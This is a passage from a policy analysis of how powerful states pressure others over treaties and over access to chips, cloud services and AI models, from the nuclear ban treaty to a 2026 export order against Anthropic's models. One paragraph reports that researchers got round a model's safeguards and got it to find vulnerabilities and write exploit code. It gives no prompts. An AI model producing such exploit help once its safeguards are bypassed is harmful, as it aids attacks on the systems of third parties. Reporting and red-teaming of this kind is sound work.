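| Only if all nuclear-armed states join | 59% |
| Only together with other European NATO members | 49% |
| Regardless of what allies do | 48% |
| Never | 13% |

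A large majority also rejected joining only if the United States did. The margin of error was up to 5.1 points, so the survey can't show whether a majority opposed joining alone, or whether that option was less popular than joining with European allies. Among respondents aged 30 or younger, 59% supported joining regardless, while 67% of those who voted for the governing parties opposed it.

The 59% has two possible explanations, and the survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons. They may expect q, the chance of punishment in the earlier model, to fall as more states join. Or they may think that joining alone would accomplish little, since a nuclear ban achieves much more if the nuclear-armed states are in it. In that case, other states' participation matters because it raises J, the benefit of joining, rather than because it lowers q. The explanations call for different remedies, because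 a coalition can protect members against punishment but can't supply the benefit that only the leading states' participation would bring.

A more recent survey measured how foreign policy professionals react when US protection is in doubt. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and experts from sixteen European NATO members rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.06 if their country doubled its defence spending, to 2.18 if the US president threatened not to defend the country unless it spent more, and to 2.35 if the US signalled unconditionally that it was abandoning the country. Even the largest increase was only about half a point, and most respondents remained opposed.

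Nearly half of them named the American alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. So a security guarantee can keep allies from acquiring nuclear weapons and also from joining the ban. Threatening to withdraw the guarantee makes allies a little more interested in independence, but the survey suggests that a conditional threat has less of this effect than actual abandonment. A leading state that threatens to cut off other countries' access to AI if they join a coalition to limit it might therefore expect only mild damage to its other aims.

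The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the respondents had a motive to exaggerate, because Washington may be less inclined to abandon allies that might otherwise build bombs. The threat in the survey was about defence budgets, and respondents might resent a threat over a treaty more, particularly if their parliament had already voted for the treaty.

### Warned or convinced

A US ally may stay out of the TPNW because Washington warned it, because the treaty conflicts with its alliance obligations, or because its government thinks nuclear weapons keep it safe. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, finds five types of explanation in the literature on nuclear treaties, including national security and international pressure, and says researchers still need to decide between them. The TPNW figures fit all three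 reasons for staying out equally well.

Sweden is the best-known case for the warning explanation. It was not in NATO, had no formal nuclear umbrella, and voted for the treaty in July 2017. That summer, according to the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, the American defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote to his Swedish counterpart that signing could damage defence cooperation and affect American help in a crisis. The government ordered an inquiry, which in January 2019 advised against signing. According to Williams (2020), in *What the Nuclear Ban Treaty Means for America's Allies*, the inquiry's reasons were that joining could harm Sweden's security and its relationship with NATO. In July 2019 the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, who had supported the treaty, announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being.

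The order of events in Sweden fits successful coercion, which statistics can miss. In the table above, Sweden is one of the 40 states that voted for the text and went no further, in the row for countries without a nuclear umbrella. But the case isn't conclusive, because the inquiry also criticised the treaty's drafting and might have given the same advice without the letter. Switzerland, which had also helped to negotiate the treaty, decided in 2018 that cooperation with NATO countries mattered more than joining, apparently without having received a similar letter.

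Pressure and belief are also hard to separate, because a threat to end defence cooperation works only on a government that values it. Sweden later valued it enough to join NATO, in 2024. Before the letter, Swedish ministers could hope that Washington would tolerate a signature, and the letter may have made them think punishment much more likely.

For NATO members, much of the difficulty of joining comes from the treaty itself. It rules out the American bombs that five of them host. As Williams points out, it also forbids parties to assist or encourage anyone in prohibited activities, so NATO members that joined would have to renounce threats to use nuclear weapons on their behalf. If the Netherlands joined, it would have to end its part in NATO's nuclear mission, which Williams thinks would leave it an outlier in the alliance or force it out. NATO has also stated that the treaty is inconsistent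 with its deterrence policy. This conflict of obligations (X in the model) would exist without any letter from Washington.

Allied leaders have also endorsed nuclear deterrence in joint declarations for many years, but a government would sign these whether it was convinced or merely reluctant to quarrel, so they are weak evidence of what it believes. Better evidence would be a government that kept defending deterrence after Washington had stopped caring whether it did, but no ally has been in that position.

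Other cases are also hard to classify. Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, attributed Argentina's failure to sign to heavy American pressure, but she was campaigning for the treaty, and Argentina said it was still analysing the text. Singapore gives the United States access to naval bases under a 2005 agreement. During the negotiations it proposed letting each state decide whether to allow nuclear weapons to pass through its territory. Other delegations didn't accept this, the final text doesn't mention transit, and Singapore abstained. This small drafting dispute may have kept Singapore out of the treaty without anyone threatening it.

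### Allies that joined

New Zealand and the Philippines are the main evidence that an American ally can join the TPNW and remain an ally. Davis Ellison, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, uses them to argue that NATO governments have been too quick to call the treaty incompatible with their alliance.

New Zealand's dispute with the United States began long before the treaty. In the mid-1980s it refused port visits by American naval ships because the United States would not say whether they carried nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS pact, which also includes Australia. New Zealand declared itself a nuclear-free zone by law in 1987, but it stayed in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement and in programmes that help the American and New Zealand armies work together. Ellison concludes that an ally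 can survive an open break with the United States.

New Zealand's experience gives a rough idea of how much a punished ally keeps, but Washington punished it for excluding nuclear ships, not for joining the TPNW. By the time it joined the treaty three decades later, it had adjusted to living without the American security guarantee, so Washington had little left to withdraw. New Zealand is also far from any likely attacker. Its case shows that a rich, remote country could bear the loss, but not that Estonia could.

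The Philippines is closer to danger, and its alliance is fully active. Its constitution, written after the 1986 revolution, rejects nuclear weapons, and it belongs to both the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone and the TPNW. American forces nevertheless rotate through the country, and the task force on Luzon has missiles that could reach targets in China. Ellison notes that Manila has not blocked American forces or challenged them over their nuclear policy, which is probably why the two commitments coexist. The alliance doesn't require the Philippines to host nuclear weapons or help plan their use, so X is close to zero, and the United States wants the bases too much to punish the government that provides them as a warning to others.

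Two countries with more doubtful positions have had a similar experience. Palau is a member of the treaty, and its agreement with the United States lets American ships and aircraft operate there without disclosing whether they carry nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan hosts a site where Russia tests re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that can carry a warhead. Williams treats both cases as tests of whether the treaty's members take their own rules seriously. They also show how a state can lower X for itself by interpreting its obligations loosely, though this weakens the treaty somewhat.

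Ellison accepts that NATO allies could not copy the Philippines without changes. They would have to leave the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and opt out of its nuclear planning, and those that host American nuclear bombs would have to return them. Spain hosts none, so it would have to change less than the Netherlands. No NATO member has tried this, so it is unknown whether the other allies would accept such partial membership.

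### The immunity agreements

The United States did withdraw aid from many countries over the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it can claim jurisdiction over a citizen of a non-member who commits such crimes on a member's territory. The US government feared prosecutions of its soldiers and officials, so from 2002 it asked governments around the world, whether or not they had joined the court, to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. The American Servicemembers' Protection Act, passed that year, barred military aid from July 2003 to court members that would not sign.

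Simmons (2009), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, notes that Senegal was the first state to ratify the court's statute, in February 1999, and that eight years later more than half of the world's states had joined despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India. About half of that period came after the American law. More states might have joined without the threat, but the threat clearly did not have the effect on the court that the nuclear umbrella seems to have had on the TPNW.

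The campaign for immunity agreements was more successful. The State Department counted more than 100 by the middle of 2005. That number overstates how well the threat worked, because many signatories, such as India and Israel, had not joined the court and gave up nothing by signing. But some members of the court also signed. Colombia, one of the largest recipients of American military aid, signed in September 2003, about two months after the United States suspended part of that aid.

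Other members refused to sign, among them Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Croatia. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, asked why some members signed and others did not. She found that American power and the threat of military sanctions explain some of the signatures but not the whole pattern. Many of the governments that refused said that they had made a promise to the court and would keep it. Governments can usually say this at little risk, but these said it while losing aid, which makes their statements more believable. Cotton and Odongo (2007) studied the same question for states that withstood the pressure in Africa, where many governments depended heavily on outside support.

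Countries that refused faced limited penalties. On 1 July 2003 the United States suspended about $47 million in military aid to 35 countries for the rest of that budget year. From late 2004 Congress extended the threat to some economic aid. The president could waive the cuts and did so for a number of countries.

The ban on military aid also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with officers in Latin America, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said in 2006 that cutting off military training was rather like the country shooting itself in the foot. Congress lifted the training restrictions that year and the rest of the ban in 2008. Governments that had refused to sign since 2003 regained their eligibility without signing.

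Some governments also faced pressure from the European Union, which supported the court and pressed countries that hoped to become members not to sign. Romania signed in August 2002, drew criticism from Brussels and never ratified the agreement. Croatia, which also wanted to join the EU, refused to sign. For such countries, giving in to Washington had a downside of its own, which the simple model would represent as a larger J for staying committed to the court.

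Membership in the court is also the best available check on the claim that alliances with the United States keep states out of the TPNW. By 2009 every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had joined the court, as had Japan, South Korea and Australia. These are largely the same countries that stay out of the nuclear ban, and they depended on American protection when they made both choices. Dependence alone therefore doesn't keep allies out of a treaty that Washington dislikes.

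Two differences seem to matter most. Joining the court did not require an ally to give up any of its defence arrangements, and the American law threatened aid cuts only against countries whose cooperation Washington could do without for a while, exempting NATO members and other major allies. European governments also believed in the court, many of them strongly, so their beliefs pushed them towards joining it and perhaps away from joining the nuclear ban.

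### What carries over to AI

The comparison suggests that the effect of alliances on a coalition to limit AI would depend on what its text forbids. A ban on autonomous weapons could resemble the TPNW for countries whose forces expect to fight alongside American units that use such weapons. Red lines on AI assistance with biological weapons would look more like the court's statute, since no alliance depends on such assistance.

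These participation rates are a poor guide to how many states would join a coalition to limit AI. Most states that joined the TPNW had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining changed little for them. That is probably one reason 61% of the states without a nuclear umbrella signed or ratified it. A binding limit on AI would apply to a technology that governments and companies use every day and hope to use more, so a state with no ally to offend might still stay out to protect its own industry.

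AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear-weapon-free zones, which date back to 1967 in Latin America and which both Mathy and the text study link to support for the ban. If those zones shape what governments want, a regional agreement on AI could help bring about a wider one, though this might take decades. If the zones only reflect what their members already wanted, founding new ones would do little. The studies can't settle this, because countries weren't assigned to zones at random.

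The US immunity campaign is a closer guide to how a leading state might behave. The United States didn't need members to leave the court, only to promise that American citizens would be exempt. It could ask members of an AI-limit coalition for something similar, such as a promise not to inspect data centres that American companies own. A state that agreed would remain a member, and any study that counted ratifications would still record a success for the coalition.

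Refusing Washington could hurt a state much more than it did in 2003. Military aid came out of one budget, went to one ministry and was often small, whereas chips, cloud services and models reach hospitals, banks and tax offices. Access to AI is also easier to divide than a defence guarantee. Washington cannot withhold a tenth of its protection from Sweden, but it could delay one chip order in ten, and that might change a cabinet's mind without provoking a public quarrel.

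## Cases in which AI access was traded, threatened or cut off

Since 2023 governments have used access to chips, cloud accounts, intelligence and minerals to get things unrelated to an AI treaty. Two of the eight episodes below were not strictly leverage. The American government cited security as its reason for the order against Anthropic's models, and Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy without a government order.

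| Episode | Who wanted what | Access at stake | Response | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2023–25 | US: a break with Chinese suppliers, then investment in America | Nvidia chips, Microsoft cloud | Agreed to both | About two years until G42, the main Emirati AI company, got its own large licence | UAE: Chinese partners and matching investment. US: risk of leaks to China |
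| Middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, 2025 | US: aligned export controls and security | Volume of advanced chips | Poland, Israel and the EU objected | Four months, never enforced | Allies: uncertainty. US: goodwill |
| Digital taxes and rules, August 2025 | US: their removal | Chips, alongside tariffs | EU refused | Chip threat not carried out | Little visible on either side |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | US: a fix for a security flaw | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic shut off all users, then added safeguards | 18 days, longer for some foreign users | Users: newest models. Anthropic: sales, and new duties to the US government |
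| International Criminal Court, 2025 | US: an end to cases against Israelis and Americans | The prosecutor's Microsoft email | Court kept its warrants and began replacing Microsoft software | No restoration known | Court: disruption and migration. Microsoft: European trust |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | EU: less oil income for Russia | Microsoft email and Teams | Nayara sued | About eight days | Nayara: a week of improvised email. Microsoft: a lawsuit and Indian distrust |
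| Ukraine, March 2025 | US: commitment to a ceasefire | Intelligence and weapons | Accepted a ceasefire proposal | About a week | Ukraine: weaker defences. US: doubts among arms buyers |
| Chinese minerals, 2025 | China: relief from tariffs and export controls | Rare earths and magnets | US made partial concessions | Worst shortages lasted about two months | Factories in several countries: lost production. China: lost sales and new competitors |

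### Chips

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, had bought Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese firms. By 2023 American officials feared that chips sold to G42 would end up helping China. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Biden administration grudgingly let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the Emirates on strict security terms that required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

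The Trump administration also asked for money. During the president's visit to the Emirates in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the Emirates would fund equally large infrastructure in the United States and that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the campus's computing. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Commerce Department issued the first licences under the deal only in October, for American companies' sites, after the Emirates had firmed up plans to invest matching sums. In November it allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

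Officials approve chips in batches, so they can ask for something new before each one. The Emirates made concessions twice to get access, and nothing prevents officials from asking a third time. But the Emirates also gained from the deal. They received far more computing than almost any country of their size, and CEPA warns that if American companies come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, the Emiratis and Saudis could gain long-term leverage of their own. Few smaller states can offer cheap energy on that scale.

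No country in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule is known to have signed the agreement that would have doubled its chip cap. The law firm Steptoe lists Poland and Israel among the allies that the tiers angered. Poland was then chairing the meetings of EU ministers, and the European Commission protested on the day the rule was published that the whole Union should be able to buy chips without limits. Microsoft, which wanted to build data centres in several middle-tier countries, also lobbied against the rule. When the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, Poland got what it wanted without conceding anything. Chip makers' lost sales probably influenced the decision more than Polish objections did, since the administration said it wanted to spread American technology.

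In a post on his social network on 25 August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips for countries that did not remove their digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets regulations. He named no country, but the terms matched the EU's two main laws on online platforms and the taxes that France, Britain and others levy on large internet companies. The European Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market. Eleven days after the post, it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case.

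The threat to chip supplies had an obvious weakness, since Nvidia would have lost a large customer if supplies had been restricted. Four days before the threat, the EU had said in a joint trade statement with Washington that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The November 2026 rule added no EU country to the licensing list.

Europe may still have made some concessions. The Commission reportedly held back the Google fine for several days because of trade talks, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing parts of its AI Act. Washington had wanted a delay, but so had many European companies. Any effect of the chip threat would be hard to separate from that of the tariffs threatened in the same post, which could have hurt Europe sooner.

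### The order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards that blocked help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and agencies use its models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, as Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. Anthropic had also offered it to the EU after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

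Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials heard about this and reportedly asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Anthropic resisted (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Sacks said publicly that the company had refused to fix the problem.

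At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied both abroad and in the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

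The letter was the same kind BIS had sent Nvidia in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore cut off a product's foreign users within hours. Export experts doubted that the law covered hosted models, since the company ships nothing abroad.

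#### Security, or something else

The stated reason was security, and nobody has produced evidence that the administration wanted anything from foreign governments. The letter is not public. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that nearly all accounts were second-hand and many came from people with a stake. One report, based on a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this concern.

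Anthropic also disputed that the flaw was serious. After two weeks of tests, it said that weaker models, including one of its own older ones and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it said the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Others suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

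The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the order the moment when the threat of a "kill switch" aimed at allies became real. Christakis disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*. Export control law depends on whether the recipient is foreign, and it gives officials no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. If officials wanted the model offline for everyone, he argued, a ban on foreigners was the strongest tool available, and the global shutdown gave them the result they wanted. He still called nationality a poor test of danger, since the order shut out a French engineer protecting a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal.

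Christakis's argument is persuasive for the first two weeks but less so for what followed. On 26 June the department allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, but no foreign ones. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter as covering "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. A Canadian working for an approved American bank could therefore use the model, while the Canadian government could not. Officials may have started with the organisations they knew best and not intended to sort users by country, but by then they were doing so.

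#### What foreign governments did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, treated the episode as a reason to diversify. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation without building alternatives (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. One unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Next Web also wrote that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. Some may have, but Fable had been public for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it.

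The European Commission said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026) and opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observed that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. French politicians from several parties called for more support for Mistral, the French developer. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the EU and several European governments still signed up to Pax Silica that same month, while the controls were in force.

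More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the curbs because defenders needed the models.

#### The terms of the return

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The company promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models, quickly share information about misuse, and set aside staff and computing for joint research. It had also announced identity checks for some users to make future export rules easier to follow, according to Techzine.

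Foreign governments gained no assurance that access would not be withdrawn again. The Commerce Department kept the power to do so, Axios reported, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Foreign Glasswing members also had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated with the government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Accounts differ on whether ENISA was already using it in June or still negotiating, so part of the delay may have been unrelated to the order.

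That article was mainly about Britain. Anthropic had released the newer Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times said this had not happened before with a major model. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, but Anthropic did not explain its decision, and OpenAI had let the institute test its new flagship model days earlier.

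The shutdown did little harm to most foreign users, since they had hardly begun to use Fable and could go back to Opus 4.8. The Commission still had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model. In the terms used earlier, V was small and s was high. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion and preparing to list its shares, had more to lose, and it gave way on testing within three weeks.

A cutoff aimed at members of a coalition might last much longer than the June order, which also deprived Americans of the models and so gave American companies a reason to fight it. Excluding a single country would be easier than checking users' nationality, because AI companies already refuse service in some places based on location and billing address. If the department had required a licence only for Denmark, Anthropic could have complied without affecting its American customers.

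### Cloud accounts

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and its earlier inquiries into Americans. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European commentators concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court.

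The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Microsoft acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services, and said that it had been in contact with the court throughout. The court as a whole stayed online. The public record does not establish whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did, perhaps to protect its other staff from being accused of helping a sanctioned person. Officials of an AI treaty's secretariat could be in Khan's position if the United States sanctioned them.

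The court did not withdraw its warrant. In late 2025 it said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Microsoft had promised that April, before the story broke, to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise covers a general shutdown, but it wouldn't obviously help an individual official whom American law forbids the company to serve.

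On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and Teams meeting services for Nayara Energy, which runs a large refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, and the EU had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier to reduce Russia's oil income. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company, and EU sanctions generally don't bind an American company's business in India. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and petitioned the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not reach its own data on services it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services around 30 July. The refinery kept operating during the suspension.

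Companies fairly often go further than sanctions law clearly requires, as Adobe did in Venezuela. According to the French AI and Digital Council, Adobe suspended its services there in October 2019, after an American executive order. The order was directed at the Venezuelan government, but Adobe announced it would close every Venezuelan account, including those of private designers and students. It reversed course within weeks, once the US Treasury had given it a licence. A firm's lawyers weigh the value of a small market against the penalty for breaking sanctions and choose the safe option. A leading state that wanted to discourage treaty members might therefore need only to make the law unclear, and small countries, whose business is worth little to the supplier, would be the first to suffer.

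### Intelligence for Ukraine

The United States paused weapons deliveries to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after a public quarrel between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office, and stopped sharing intelligence two days later. The administration wanted Ukraine to commit to negotiations with Russia. Ukraine also lost access to Maxar's commercial satellite images, which it received through an American government programme. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States immediately resumed weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing.

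The cutoff of American intelligence to Ukraine is the clearest success on this list, and the access was the hardest to replace. Ukraine used the intelligence to aim long-range weapons and to get warning of missile launches, and no European ally could supply as much at short notice. But Ukraine conceded little to get it back. The ceasefire it offered also needed Russia's agreement, and Russia did not agree on those terms, so the offer mostly put pressure on Moscow.

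How much the pause harmed Ukraine militarily is disputed. Within days of it, Russian troops retook Sudzha, a town in the part of Russia that Ukraine had occupied. They had been gaining ground there for months and were already threatening Ukrainian supply lines, so the loss of intelligence may only have sped up a retreat. For the United States, the main harm was a loss of trust. Portugal's defence minister, for example, cited American unpredictability when he cast doubt on buying F-35 fighter aircraft.

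Emails about an AI treaty would probably put a government under far less pressure than that. But Ukraine's experience shows the risk of depending on the same American companies and agencies for many purposes. Much of what a military uses, from satellite images to targeting software, passes through them, and a dispute about one subject can stop it all.

### China's minerals

Export restrictions can harm states outside the dispute that prompted them, as China's did in 2025. On 4 April, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements, and magnets made with them, to any country. In May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week. Outside the United States, Suzuki halted production of a car in Japan, and several European parts makers closed production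 lines.

The United States retaliated in late May by restricting exports to China, including jet-engine parts and chip-design software. In London in June, the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences and the United States would lift those restrictions. In October China announced the much broader controls on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later, at a meeting in South Korea, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those on it.

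Beijing got partial relief but lost sales and encouraged competitors. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Cutting off chips would presumably also encourage replacements, though an advanced chip plant takes much longer to replicate than a mine.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner would move its technology abroad. China responded on 4 October by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. These chips are simple, cost a few cents each and have nothing to do with AI, but cars need hundreds of them, and Honda cut production in North America. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch government backed down on 19 November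 by suspending its order. ASML's lithography machines give the Netherlands more counter-leverage than almost any other small country has, but as far as is known, it never threatened to withhold them.

Chinese AI models have not yet been part of such a dispute. The Business Standard opinion column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* described reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss export bans on their best models, and that legal scholars were drafting a law that would let the government keep frontier systems in the country.

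### What a list like this leaves out

Nearly every episode in this section became public because somebody had a reason to talk about it. Trump announced his chip threat himself. Hundreds of millions of people could see that Fable 5 had stopped working, Nayara went to court, and G42 wanted American officials to know that it had dropped its Chinese suppliers. A government that gave in to a private warning would usually rather keep quiet about it, and so would the officials who issued the warning.

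Counting only publicized cases can greatly understate how often threats succeed. In an invented example, a leading state privately threatens 20 governments. Fourteen comply quietly. The other six resist, go public and are cut off, after which two give in. The threats succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%, but a researcher relying on press reports would find two successes in six cases, or 33%. Drezner described this bias for sanctions, and it would be worse for AI access because a late chip shipment attracts less attention than a blockade.

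The order to Anthropic became known at once because the company published a statement and its customers lost a product. A letter holding back one university's chip order might not become public, because it would affect only a handful of people, most of whom would blame the supplier. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters.

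The selection of cases also distorts how long cutoffs seem to last. Several cutoffs in the table ended within three weeks, perhaps because they visibly harmed people who could complain. Slow, partial withholding is harder to date and rarely has an official end. The nearest example is G42's two-year wait for chips, which is in the table only because the company and the licences were prominent.

The silence doesn't prove hidden coercion either. Suspicious observers can see a threat in any late licence, as some Europeans did in Khan's lost email, and a government that finds a treaty expensive may be glad to let people think Washington forbade it. Licensing data could help a little. If chip licences for one country began to take twice as long soon after its government endorsed a treaty, while those for similar countries did not, that would be worth investigating, although a single large and complicated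 order could cause the same delay.

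## Cases in which states were threatened over joining an agreement

In October 2025 the United States openly threatened governments that supported a carbon price for shipping. In August 2026 it emerged that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling its AI partners that they could not also belong to a Chinese-led organisation. These cases are closer to pressure on states joining a coalition to limit AI than the disputes over chips and cloud accounts are, because Washington objected to what other governments were joining or voting for.

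### Pax Silica, WAICO and Kazakhstan

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed a declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). In the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories recognise that a reliable supply chain is indispensable to their economic security. Helberg was blunter with reporters, saying he wanted a competitive edge "so steep, so insurmountable" that no adversary could overcome it, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026).

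Members can take part in shared investments in AI projects, though the value of this is hard to determine. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

Kazakhstan and the European Union joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026. The same day, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The statement's signatories declare a "common purpose" with the United States on AI and take on no obligations. Italy joined Pax Silica in July, bringing the number of signatories to 25, including the United States and the EU.

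On 16 July, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

Kazakhstan also signed, and did so openly. At the opening of the World AI Conference the next day, President Tokayev stood at President Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and Guterres, according to RUSI. Three weeks earlier, his AI minister had signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. No other state is known to have joined both.

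### The draft letter

Reuters first reported the US letter on 14 August, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The letter was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to its text, "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and a state that had committed itself by signing the Pax Silica declaration could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with "expectations" that clashed with American ones. The letter did not name China, but an anonymous American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways" and that countries joining Beijing's framework would be excluded from Pax Silica.

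Under the letter's wording, a government such as Kazakhstan could argue that an organisation for AI governance doesn't duplicate a supply-chain framework, or that WAICO expects nothing of it that conflicts with Pax Silica. At least ten of the 35 recipients had not joined Pax Silica, so for them the letter would have set a condition of entry rather than threatened expulsion.

There is no public evidence that the State Department sent the draft. It was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether officials might change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later, the department had still not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

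Later events suggest that if the department did send something, it did not enforce it. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both bodies on 22 October. On 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026), an opinion piece in The Astana Times, still treated the two partnerships as an asset. Radio Azattyq reported that Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, met in Washington that month with Kazakhstan's special representative for negotiations with the United States, and that the public account of their meeting was cordial.

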